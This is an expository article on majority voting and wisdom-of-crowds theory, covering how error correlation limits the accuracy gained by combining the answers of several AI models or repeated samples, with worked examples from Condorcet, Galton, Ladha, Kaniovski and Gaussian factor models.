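# Wisdom of crowds and majority voting among correlated AI models

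## Majority votes, crowd averages and what independence means

Majority voting combines several answers to a question by choosing the one that more than half of the voters gave. Over many questions, the combined answers are often more accurate than the typical voter's and sometimes more accurate than any single voter's, an effect called the "wisdom of crowds". In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority verdict depends on the number of voters, and in 1907 the English statistician Francis Galton published a study of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. In both cases the gain comes from voters making different mistakes, and it is far from certain that AI models do.

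*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) includes combining the inputs of several AI agents among the problems this theory covers. There are four common settings. A developer can ask one model the same question many times and return the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. The answers can instead come from several different models. A panel of models can judge a piece of work by majority vote. Agents can also read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote. In all four settings, "voter" means whatever casts one vote, whether a model, a single sampled answer or an agent.

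### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet assumed a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same accuracy p, the share of questions that the voter answers correctly, and p is above one half. The votes are independent, so knowing that one voter was right gives no information about whether another was. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is right whenever at least (n+1)/2 of them are, which has probability

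P(n) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take three voters with p = 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

| Accuracy of one voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 15 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 0.950 |
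| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.050 |

Accuracy rises along the first row, where p = 0.7, because added voters correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. Two voters added to a panel of three can change the outcome only if the first three split two to one. Exactly one of the three is right with probability 0.189, and the majority then becomes right if both new voters are right (probability 0.49). Exactly two are right with probability 0.441, and the majority then becomes wrong if both new voters are wrong (probability 0.09). The overall probability is 0.093 for a correction and 0.040 for a reversal into error, so five voters reach an accuracy of 0.837. The ratio of these two probabilities is p to 1−p for any panel size. When p is below one half, each added pair therefore lowers accuracy, as in the bottom row, and the best jury is a single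 voter, as MathWorld notes. When p is barely above one half, accuracy rises slowly, and at p = 0.51 it takes about ten thousand voters to reach 0.98.

Many questions people ask AI models have more than two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reports a result by List and Goodin (2001) for plurality votes, which select the answer with the most votes. If voters are independent and each is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one, a large crowd still converges on the truth. Voters who are right 40% of the time can be good enough, as long as they choose each wrong answer less than 40% of the time.

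As n grows, P(n) tends to 1, so a large enough crowd of mediocre voters would almost never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conclusion untenable and suggests that it may be a reason to reject the theorem's premises.

### Galton's ox and the crowd-error identity

Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined numerical guesses from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and sorted the remaining 787. The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. He remarked that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory", which comes close to an independence condition.

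Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked Galton's worksheets and found mistakes in both numbers. The middle guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton supplied only in a later letter, was also 1,197 lb to the nearest pound.

Galton preferred the median because a majority of the voters would judge any other value too high or too low. Dietrich and List add that the median resists extreme guesses. One extra card with a guess of a million lb would have raised the mean by more than 1,200 lb but barely moved the median. The median also connects crowd estimates to majority voting, because when a question has only two answers, coded 0 and 1, the median of an odd number of votes is the majority vote.

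The mean has an exact piece of arithmetic behind it. Write sᵢ for the individual guesses, c for their mean and t for the truth. Then

(c − t)² = average of (sᵢ − t)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves this line by line. If sᵢ is an individual guess, c is the crowd's mean and t is the true value, then each individual error sᵢ − t equals (sᵢ − c) + (c − t). Squaring this and averaging over the crowd gives the variance plus the crowd's squared error plus a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

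Wallis reports a standard deviation of 61.9 lb for the guesses of the ox's weight, so the identity becomes 0 = 3,831 − 3,831. A typical guess was off by about 60 lb, and the errors cancelled. Scott Page, a social scientist who popularized the identity as the "diversity prediction theorem", gives 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4 in his lecture slides. Those figures match the nineteen percentiles in Galton's printed table and the uncorrected weight. Krogh and Vedelsby had already used the same relation for committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), calling the spread "ambiguity". *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to probability forecasts averaged over AI models.

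The identity is only algebra, so it holds even when the guesses are not independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out. Because the spread cannot be negative, the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members, but it can exceed that of the best member. At Plymouth, one card had exactly 1,197 lb on it, so the mean only matched the best single guess. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) observes that a median, such as Galton's, is always closer to the truth than the half of the guesses that lie on the side away from the truth. The same paper says that much of the evidence for crowd wisdom rests on anecdotes, including the one about the ox.

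A wider spread of guesses does not by itself make a crowd more accurate. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 110. The crowd's error is zero, and the identity gives 0 = 66.7 − 66.7. If the last guess is 170 instead, the spread rises to 1,266.7, but the average individual error rises more, to 1,666.7, and the crowd's estimate is 20 too high. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to Page, with a case in which the spread more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

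An error that everybody shares hurts averaging most. Adding 20 to each of the original guesses makes them 110, 120 and 130. The spread is still 66.7, but the crowd's squared error rises from 0 to 400, and more guesses with the same bias will not reduce it. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes the usual explanation of crowd wisdom, which is that errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth and cancel. When errors do not fall evenly, the average of a larger crowd converges on the wrong number.

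### Error correlation

When answers are either right or wrong, a shared bias shows up as two voters getting the same questions wrong. Suppose voters A and B answer the same 200 questions and each gets 140 right, so p = 0.7 for both.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 106 | 34 |
| A wrong | 34 | 26 |

If their records were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions, or 98 of them, and both wrong on 18. They are in fact both right on 106 and both wrong on 26. The error correlation, ρ, puts this excess on a standard scale:

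ρ = (share both right − p²) / (p(1−p)) = (0.53 − 0.49) / 0.21 = 0.19.

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, also called phi, applied to two columns of ones and zeros. (If the voters' accuracies differ, their product replaces p², and the denominator becomes the product of the two standard deviations.) The coefficient is 0 for independent records and 1 when the voters are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. It is negative when one voter tends to succeed where the other fails. ρ does not depend on which wrong answer each voter gave. That makes no difference with two possible answers, but with more, two voters can fail on the same question and still split their votes.

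### Independent across questions, or on each question

The table does not show why A and B fail together. They may have conferred, but two voters who never had contact can produce the same counts if half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Let θ be the per-question accuracy, the chance that a voter answers a given question correctly, and suppose it is 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones.

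| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions (θ = 0.9) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 hard questions (θ = 0.5) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All 200 questions | 106 | 34 | 34 | 26 |

Within both the easy half and the hard half, the counts are exactly what independence would give. The correlation of 0.19 appears only when one adds the rows. If A got a question right, the question was probably easy, so B probably got it right too.

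"Independent" therefore has two meanings. Voters are independent across questions if, over the whole set, one voter's success carries no information about another's. They are independent given the question if this holds once the question is fixed. The second kind does not bring the first with it. When voters are independent given the question and share the same θ on each, the correlation across questions is

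ρ = variance of θ / (p(1−p)),

which is zero only if every question is equally hard. In the example θ lies 0.2 above or below its mean of 0.7, so its variance is 0.04 and ρ is again 0.19. (If two voters find different questions hard, the covariance of their two θs takes the place of the variance, and it can be zero or negative.)

Condorcet's formula, with average accuracy used as p, requires votes to be independent across questions. For three voters with p = 0.7, it gives a majority accuracy of 78.4%. On the mixed set above, a majority of three voters is right 97.2% of the time on the easy half and 50% of the time on the hard half, or 73.6% overall. The gain over a single voter is 3.6 percentage points, less than half the expected 8.4, although no voter influenced any other.

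The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people. A secret ballot stops voters from affecting one another, but shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot courtroom can still push their votes in the same direction. One can restore independence by holding fixed everything the voters have in common. But some of the situations fixed in this way will be misleading, and in those voters are wrong more often than right, which violates Condorcet's other assumption, that their accuracy is above one half. The two assumptions are hardly ever believable together, because independence is believable when a great deal is held fixed and accuracy above one half when very little is. Condorcet saw at least part of this difficulty. According to Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, the fourth part of the 1785 book discusses voters whose accuracy differs from one decision to the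 next and members who influence each other's votes.

Repeated samples from one model are independent given the question, because each is a fresh random draw from the same distribution of answers. Across questions, the samples tend to be right or wrong together, unless the model is equally likely to answer every question correctly.

Copying removes independence in both senses. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and the independent votes are each right with probability p = 0.7, and the chance of copying is 0.4. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the majority of a large crowd is wrong too, and the crowd's accuracy settles at the leader's 0.7. If the chance of copying is 0.2, each follower is right with probability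 0.56 when the leader is wrong, and a large crowd can outvote the leader.

In the extreme case, everyone always copies one voter. The error correlation is then 1, and the majority is right exactly when that voter is, so accuracy is 0.7 whether the crowd has fifteen members or fifteen thousand. If the crowd is averaging numerical guesses instead, the spread of the guesses is zero, so by the identity the crowd's error equals the error of the one shared guess.

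## How correlation between voters weakens the jury theorem

Most panels fall between independence and perfect copying, and the variance of the vote share is a first measure of how much their extra votes help.

### The effective number of votes

Let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i answers a question correctly and 0 if not. Suppose that every voter has accuracy p and every pair of voters has error correlation ρ. Each Xᵢ then has variance p(1−p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of the n variances plus the covariances of the n(n−1) ordered pairs:

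np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p).

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

p(1−p)(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n.

For independent votes this is just p(1−p)/n. The share of correct votes among n correlated voters therefore varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones, and this is the effective number of votes. Survey statisticians know the denominator as the design effect, a term associated with Leslie Kish. Twenty interviews in one village tell a pollster less about a country than twenty interviews spread across it, because neighbours resemble one another, and the design effect is the factor by which the clustering inflates the variance of the survey's average.

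If the correlation ρ between each pair of voters is 0.4, nine voters count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.14 independent voters. As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a group of any size counts as fewer than 2.5 independent voters.

| Error correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 101 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.73 | 6.43 | 16.83 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.18 | 10 |
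| 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

These figures measure the precision of an average. For nine independent voters with p = 0.7, the share of correct votes has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.4, the standard deviation rises to 31 points, and adding voters without limit lowers it only to 29.

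The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often the share of correct votes drops below one half, so a panel with about five effective votes can be less accurate than five independent voters. In the earlier example, where half the questions were easy (θ = 0.9) and half were hard (θ = 0.5), ρ was 0.19, which puts the upper limit at 5.25 effective votes. A huge panel gets nearly all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of about 75%. Five independent voters with p = 0.7 have a majority accuracy of 83.7%, and even three are more accurate than the huge panel.

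### Averages of numbers

Averaged guesses obey similar arithmetic, with one complication. Suppose each guess is the truth plus three errors. There is a bias b that never changes and is common to all voters. There is a shared error, which is the same for everyone on a given question but varies between questions with variance τ². And there is a private error with variance σ², independent from one voter to the next. Averaging n guesses divides only the private variance by n, so the expected squared error of the average is

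b² + τ² + σ²/n.

Suppose people guess the weights of many oxen. Their guesses share a constant bias (b = 10 lb) and an error that varies from ox to ox (standard deviation τ = 20 lb), and each guess also has its own independent error (standard deviation σ = 60 lb). The root-mean-square error is 64 lb for one guess, 30 lb for the average of nine and 23 lb for the average of a hundred. It never falls below 22.4 lb, however many guesses are averaged, because averaging reduces only the independent errors.

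The correlation between two voters' errors here is τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 0.1, so nine guesses count as only five independent ones. Bias does not affect this figure, because a correlation coefficient uses deviations from each voter's own mean error. Guesses with uncorrelated errors can therefore all be biased 10 lb too high. A constant bias is easy to remove by comparing past guesses with the truth, but the shared error changes from question to question, so subtracting a constant does not correct it.

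### Opinion leaders and a limit on average correlation

In the opinion-leader model of Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies the leader with probability π. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates π into an error correlation, ρ. Two votes have a common source only if both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π², so ρ = π² when the leader and the voters are equally accurate.

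When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability (1−π)p. A large crowd outvotes the mistaken leader if this probability exceeds one half, which happens when π is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.7, the threshold is π = 0.286, which corresponds to ρ = 0.082. The table gives the majority's accuracy above and below this threshold.

| Chance of copying | ρ | 3 voters | 9 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
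|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

In the lower row, accuracy rises and then falls as the panel grows, because a panel of nine sometimes outvotes a mistaken leader by luck, but a panel of 101 rarely does. The effective number of votes keeps rising towards 6.25 even as accuracy falls.

Karge also reports a threshold for questions with more than two options. It depends on Δ, the margin by which the average voter, when not copying, is more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. The crowd converges on the truth as long as π is below Δ/(1+Δ), however bad the leader is. With two options and p = 0.7, Δ is 0.4 and the threshold is again 0.286.

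Ladha (1992) asked how much correlation a majority can withstand when nobody knows where the correlation comes from. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, state his result as a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right:

d² / (σ² + d²).

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus n/2, and σ² is now the variance of the number of correct votes. The bound needs only average accuracy and pairwise correlations. When all voters have accuracy p and all pairs have correlation ρ, it becomes

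(p−½)² / ((p−½)² + p(1−p)/m),

where m is the effective number of votes. If average correlation shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, m grows without limit and the bound tends to 1, so Condorcet's conclusion stands. If ρ stays at 0.4, m stays below 2.5, and for p = 0.7 the bound never exceeds 0.32.

According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha derived conditions under which the majority still does better than the average voter. One such condition comes from requiring the bound to be at least p, which holds when 1/m is no greater than ((p−½)/p)². In a large panel 1/m is close to ρ, so voters with p = 0.7 meet the condition up to a correlation of about 0.082, the same value at which an opinion leader becomes impossible to outvote. The limit is lower for weaker voters, who have the most to gain from a crowd. It is 0.028 for p = 0.6 and 0.198 for p = 0.9.

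The bound is often loose, so a panel that exceeds these limits may still do well. For nine independent voters with p = 0.7, the lower bound on majority accuracy is 0.63, while the true accuracy is 0.90.

### Voters who share evidence

All jurors in a courtroom see the same body of evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, therefore assume that the truth influences votes only through the evidence. In the working-paper version, Dietrich and List (2002) assume that every possible body of evidence has an ideal reading, the verdict that the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to vote for that verdict, and that jurors interpret the evidence independently of one another.

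Under these assumptions, the majority converges on the ideal reading as the jury grows, so its accuracy converges on the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose that the evidence points to the correct verdict in 90% of cases and that each juror reads it ideally with probability 0.8. One juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A majority of nine is right with probability 0.884, and no jury exceeds 0.9. When the evidence misleads, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, with the error rate rising from 80% for a single juror to 98% for a majority of nine.

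Dietrich and List apply this to criminal trials. A unanimous guilty vote by a thousand jurors makes it almost certain that the evidence points to guilt. But if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, there is still a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent. A court that demands 95% certainty could then never convict, however large the jury.

They contrast this with a case in which each juror has separately obtained an independent item of evidence, such as a different view of the crime scene. Condorcet's theorem applies there because each new juror brings new information as well as a new reading. Shared evidence lowers the limit, whereas in most earlier models of dependence the limit stayed at 1 and correlation changed only how fast a crowd approached it, provided the correlation was not too strong.

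Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) generalized the argument from evidence to everything that voters have in common. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes are independent once all these circumstances are fixed, and every voter then has the same accuracy θ, which may be below one half. The theorem requires only that θ exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, so that 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as common as 0.1. Accuracy then never falls as an odd-sized group grows, and it converges on

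(probability that θ > ½) + ½ × (probability that θ = ½).

The mixed set of easy and hard questions satisfies the requirement, and the formula gives its limit as 0.75. The opinion leader with π = 0.4 does not satisfy it. Followers are right with probability 0.82 when the leader is right and 0.42 when the leader is wrong, so θ is 0.08 below one half in the 30% of cases where the leader is wrong, and it is never exactly 0.08 above one half. This is why the larger panel in the earlier table could be less accurate.

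### What pairwise correlation leaves open

Kaniovski (2008) showed in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that each voter's accuracy p and the correlation ρ between votes do not determine the accuracy of a majority. For three voters with p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.2, he computed the lowest and highest majority accuracy consistent with those values.

| | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Majority accuracy |
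|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.844 |
| ρ = 0.2, worst case | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| ρ = 0.2, best case | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The worst panel is less accurate than any one of its members, and the best panel is more accurate than a panel of independent voters, even though both average 0.75 wrong votes per question. In the worst panel, most of the wrong votes come in pairs, which is just enough to outvote the third member. In the best panel, they come either singly, which leaves the majority correct, or three at a time, which is one more than it takes to make the majority wrong.

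Even when p is known, ρ does not determine how often a majority of three voters is right. Let q be the probability that two given voters are both right and r the probability that all three are. Adding q over the three pairs counts each question with exactly two correct votes once and each question with three correct votes three times. Exactly two voters are therefore right with probability 3q − 3r, and the majority is right with probability 3q − 2r. The values of p and ρ determine q, which is 0.6 here, but r can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55.

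Getting a single answer requires an assumption about r. Kaniovski proved that if all dependence is pairwise, with every higher-order correlation equal to zero, positive correlation always lowers the majority accuracy of competent voters. The three voters in the example then reach 0.788. His other theorem uses the distribution closest to independent voting, measured by squared differences, among those with the required p and ρ. Wherever this solution yields valid probabilities, correlation has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority, and the three voters reach 0.844, the same as independent voters.

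There is no special reason to think either assumption describes a real panel, but the pairwise one shows how a jury can do worse than a single voter. It implies that three competent voters beat one of them only if ρ is below one third. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, the majority is right 59% of the time. Adding voters can also lower accuracy. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.2, it drops from 61.9% for three voters to 61.3% for five. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, point out that the highest correlation this model allows shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the model suits committees but not large crowds with a fixed ρ.

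### Negative correlation

If three voters are each right on two thirds of the questions, and each is wrong on a different third, every question gets two correct votes and one wrong one, so the majority is always right. The correlation between any two voters' errors is −0.5. With three independent voters of the same accuracy, the majority would be right 74% of the time.

Arrhenius and Markström describe the same arrangement for a panel of any odd size n, with exactly (n+1)/2 correct votes on every question. They present it as a case where Ladha's bound goes to zero even though the majority is always right. This seems to be a mistake, because the number of correct votes is constant, so its variance is zero and the bound equals 1.

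Large panels cannot have much negative correlation. If two voters always disagree on yes-or-no questions, a third must agree with one of them each time. Because a variance cannot be negative, the average correlation among n voters is at least −1/(n−1), which is −0.5 for three voters and −0.125 for nine. Negative correlation also helps the majority only if the voters are right often enough. If three voters are each right on a different third of the questions, every question gets only one correct vote and the majority is always wrong.

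In practice, common causes usually make the correlation positive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

### When the theorem survives

Condorcet's limit can hold even when voters are correlated. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proved that a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer as the population grows if the average covariance between voters tends to zero and some mild conditions on competence hold. The result covers majority votes, plurality votes and averages of numerical estimates. Ladha's condition on large crowds is a special case.

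A majority vote can still converge on the correct answer when correlation is strong, as long as the correlation stays local. Suppose voters form groups of ten, the members of each group always vote alike, and the groups are independent of one another. Then 1,000 voters count as 100 independent voters and 10,000 count as 1,000, so the effective number keeps growing. Pivato shows that voters linked by a social network can meet the condition for convergence if the network is not too richly connected. Discussion before the vote does not prevent convergence either, provided that no individual has too much influence on the others.

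A panel fails the condition when each new voter is as strongly correlated with the existing members as they are with one another. This happens with repeated samples from one model, because the variance of θ across questions determines their correlation, and drawing more samples does not change it.

Pivato lists strategic voting as another possible source of correlation, after the spread of opinions and common information, and cites Austen-Smith and Banks (1996). A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so a strategic voter considers what the others must know when it does. In a jury of twelve that convicts only by unanimous vote, one juror's vote is decisive only if the other eleven have voted to convict. If those eleven voted honestly, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, and the juror may vote to convict despite a private impression of innocence. Such reasoning can make votes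 correlated, but it is a different problem from errors that voters share because they read the same evidence or copy the same source. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) does not measure how much shared errors reduce a majority's accuracy. Pivato also considers the strategic problem less serious than it looks. McLennan (1998) had shown that when all voters want the correct answer, the voting strategies that give the group its best chance of being right are also an equilibrium, so no voter has a reason to depart from them.

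## Why two panels with the same correlation can differ in accuracy

The range of possible accuracy that Kaniovski found for three voters widens as the panel grows. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, a majority vote of three can be right on 57% to 83% of questions, and a majority vote of nine on 50% to 90%. At the bottom of the range for nine voters, exactly four are right on 45% of the questions, one vote short of a majority, while at the top, exactly five are right on 45%. Zaigraev and Kaniovski (2010), in *Exact bounds on the probability of at least k successes*, find such limits by linear programming.

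### Accuracy question by question

Where a panel falls in this range depends on how its wrong votes are spread over the questions. Suppose, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, that all voters have the same accuracy θ on a given question and are independent given the question. Condorcet's formula then applies to each question, with θ in place of p. A majority of nine is right with probability 0.901 on a question where θ = 0.7, but 0.310 where θ = 0.42. The panel's accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all questions.

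As the panel grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 on questions where θ is above one half and to 0 where it is below. Ties aside, the panel's accuracy therefore tends to the share of questions where θ exceeds one half, which is the limit in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. Their requirement on how θ is spread around one half guarantees that accuracy never falls as the panel grows, but it does not affect the limit.

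*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the model from a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that the model is more general than it looks. The theorem applies if voters are interchangeable, so that only the number of correct votes matters, regardless of who cast them, and if one could keep adding such voters forever. Their votes then behave as if each question had its own θ and every voter were right with that probability, independently of the others.

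The accuracy of a large panel depends on the share of questions on which θ exceeds one half. The mean and variance of θ determine p and ρ, but not this share. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Ladha (1993) used the same representation to show that, under broad conditions, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, by a margin that shrinks as correlation rises. Those conditions do not cover every distribution of θ.

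### Two panels with p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.40

In the copying panel, all members copy one voter on 40% of the questions and vote independently on the rest. The members and the voter they copy each have accuracy 0.7. When they copy, the members are all right or all wrong, so θ is 1 on 28% of the questions, 0 on 12% and 0.7 on the remaining 60%. The mean of θ is 0.70. Its variance is 0.28 × 0.3² + 0.12 × 0.7² = 0.084, and dividing by p(1−p) = 0.21 gives ρ = 0.40.

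In the trick-question panel, every member is right on 48.3% of the questions. The others are trick questions, on which each member is right with probability 0.42, independently of the other members. The mean of θ is 0.483 + 0.517 × 0.42 = 0.70, and the variance is 0.483 × 0.3² + 0.517 × 0.28² = 0.084, so ρ is again 0.40.

| Majority accuracy | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
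| Copying panel | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Trick-question panel | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Adding members makes the copying panel more accurate and the trick-question panel less accurate. Comparing members two at a time can't distinguish the panels, because in each panel any two members are both right on 57.4% of the questions and both wrong on 17.4%.

Each nine-member panel casts an average of 2.7 wrong votes per question. In the copying panel, 40% of the wrong votes fall on questions that all nine members get wrong, though five wrong votes would be enough to make the majority wrong. The rest are spread thinly over questions that the majority usually gets right. In the trick-question panel, all the wrong votes fall on the trick questions. Each trick question gets an average of 5.2 wrong votes, which is just enough to outvote the correct members.

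Accuracy approaches a different limit in the opinion-leader model, where each voter decides separately whether to copy the leader. At ρ = 0.4, a large crowd cannot outvote a mistaken leader, so its accuracy approaches the leader's, which is 0.70.

It is a mistake to put the effective number of votes into Condorcet's formula, because panels with the same effective number can differ in accuracy. With nine members, the copying panel and the trick-question panel both have 2.14 effective votes. With p = 0.7, the formula gives 0.70 for one vote and 0.784 for three, so any reasonable value for 2.14 votes lies between them. The copying panel's accuracy of 0.82 is above that range, and the trick-question panel's 0.64 is below it. Bay and Yearick likewise treat the effective number as exact only for the share of correct answers, and they separately analyse the answer that a vote selects.

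Among panels that fit the per-question model with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the limiting accuracy can be as low as 0.448 or as high as 0.952. Both extremes come from nearly the same set of questions. Suppose θ is 1 on 44.8% of them, 0 on 4.8%, and very close to one half on the remaining 50.4%. An enormous panel gets all of that last group right if θ is slightly above one half there, and all of it wrong if θ is slightly below. A panel of nine would be right about 70% of the time either way, because nine votes are too few to reliably distinguish a θ of 0.51 from a θ of 0.49.

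### The one-factor Gaussian model

When the distribution of θ is unknown, one can assume a shape for it. The usual choice is the one-factor Gaussian model, in which p and one other number determine the whole distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies this model to AI models answering yes-or-no questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies it to panels of AI models that approve or reject a piece of work.

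The model gives every voter j a hidden score on each question:

Zⱼ = √r U + √(1−r) ξⱼ.

U is the shared factor. It has one value per question, the same for all voters, and can be read as how easy the question is. ξⱼ is private noise, with a separate value for each voter. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights √r and √(1−r) give each score a variance of r + (1−r) = 1 and any two voters' scores a correlation of r, called the latent correlation.

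The voter is wrong when the score falls below the threshold −Φ⁻¹(p) and right otherwise, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The voter is therefore wrong with probability 1−p. For p = 0.8, the threshold is −0.84, and 20% of scores lie below it.

Once U has a value, only the private noise is left to chance, so the votes are independent given the question, with

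θ = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √r U) / √(1−r) ).

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, a voter is right with probability 0.91 on a question of average ease (U = 0). The probability falls to 0.54 at U = −1 and to 0.13 at U = −2.

The error floor follows from looking at the middle voter. If one ranks an odd number of voters by score, the majority is wrong exactly when the middle score is below the threshold. U moves all scores by the same amount, so, as Li and Hai show, the middle score is √r U plus √(1−r) times the middle value of the private noise. In a large panel the middle noise value is close to zero, because the noise is as often positive as negative. That leaves √r U. The majority is then wrong when √r U is below −Φ⁻¹(p), or equivalently when U is below −Φ⁻¹(p)/√r. The probability of this is the error floor:

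Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r).

For p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the majority of a very large panel is wrong when U is below −0.84/0.775 ≈ −1.09, which happens on 13.9% of questions. If r is 0.3, the majority's error rate can fall to 6.2%. A single voter is wrong on 20% of questions in both cases.

| Error rate for p = 0.8 | 1 voter | 3 voters | 9 voters | 101 voters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% | below 0.1% | 0 |
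| r = 0.3 | 20% | 14.1% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| r = 0.6 | 20% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |

At r = 0.6, nine voters achieve most of the improvement that any number of voters could. At r = 0.3, the possible improvement is larger but takes more voters to achieve. Voting also reduces error by a larger proportion when the individual voters are more accurate. At r = 0.6, the lowest error rate that adding voters can achieve is 4.9% for voters with p = 0.9, about half of one voter's 10%, and 37.2% for voters with p = 0.6, only slightly below one voter's 40%.

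Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes gets below this floor if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Suppose 70% of a huge panel votes yes. Either the answer is yes and θ is 0.7, or the answer is no and θ is 0.3. In the Gaussian model with p above one half, the first case is always more likely, so the best rule is to follow the majority. The result depends on the distribution assumed for θ. A huge trick-question panel always splits 42 to 58 on a trick question, so anyone who knew this could answer those questions correctly every time by picking the minority's answer.

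### Estimating r, and why it is not ρ

The hidden scores can't be observed, so r has to be inferred from records of right and wrong answers. The method, called tetrachoric correlation, uses the number of questions that two voters both get wrong. Voters A and B from the earlier example each got 140 of 200 questions right, and both were wrong on 26, or 13%. With p = 0.7, both thresholds are at −0.52. Both scores would fall below the threshold on 9% of questions if r were 0, 12.8% if r were 0.3, and 17.3% if r were 0.6. The observed 13% corresponds to r ≈ 0.31.

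The error correlation ρ for the same two voters was 0.19. It is smaller than the latent correlation r because it is calculated from the recorded answers, which show only which side of the threshold each score fell on. The gap depends on the voters' accuracy p. If r is 0.6, ρ is 0.41 for voters with p = 0.5, 0.37 for p = 0.8 and 0.27 for p = 0.95. Two benchmarks can therefore give different values of ρ for models with the same latent correlation on both, because one benchmark is easier.

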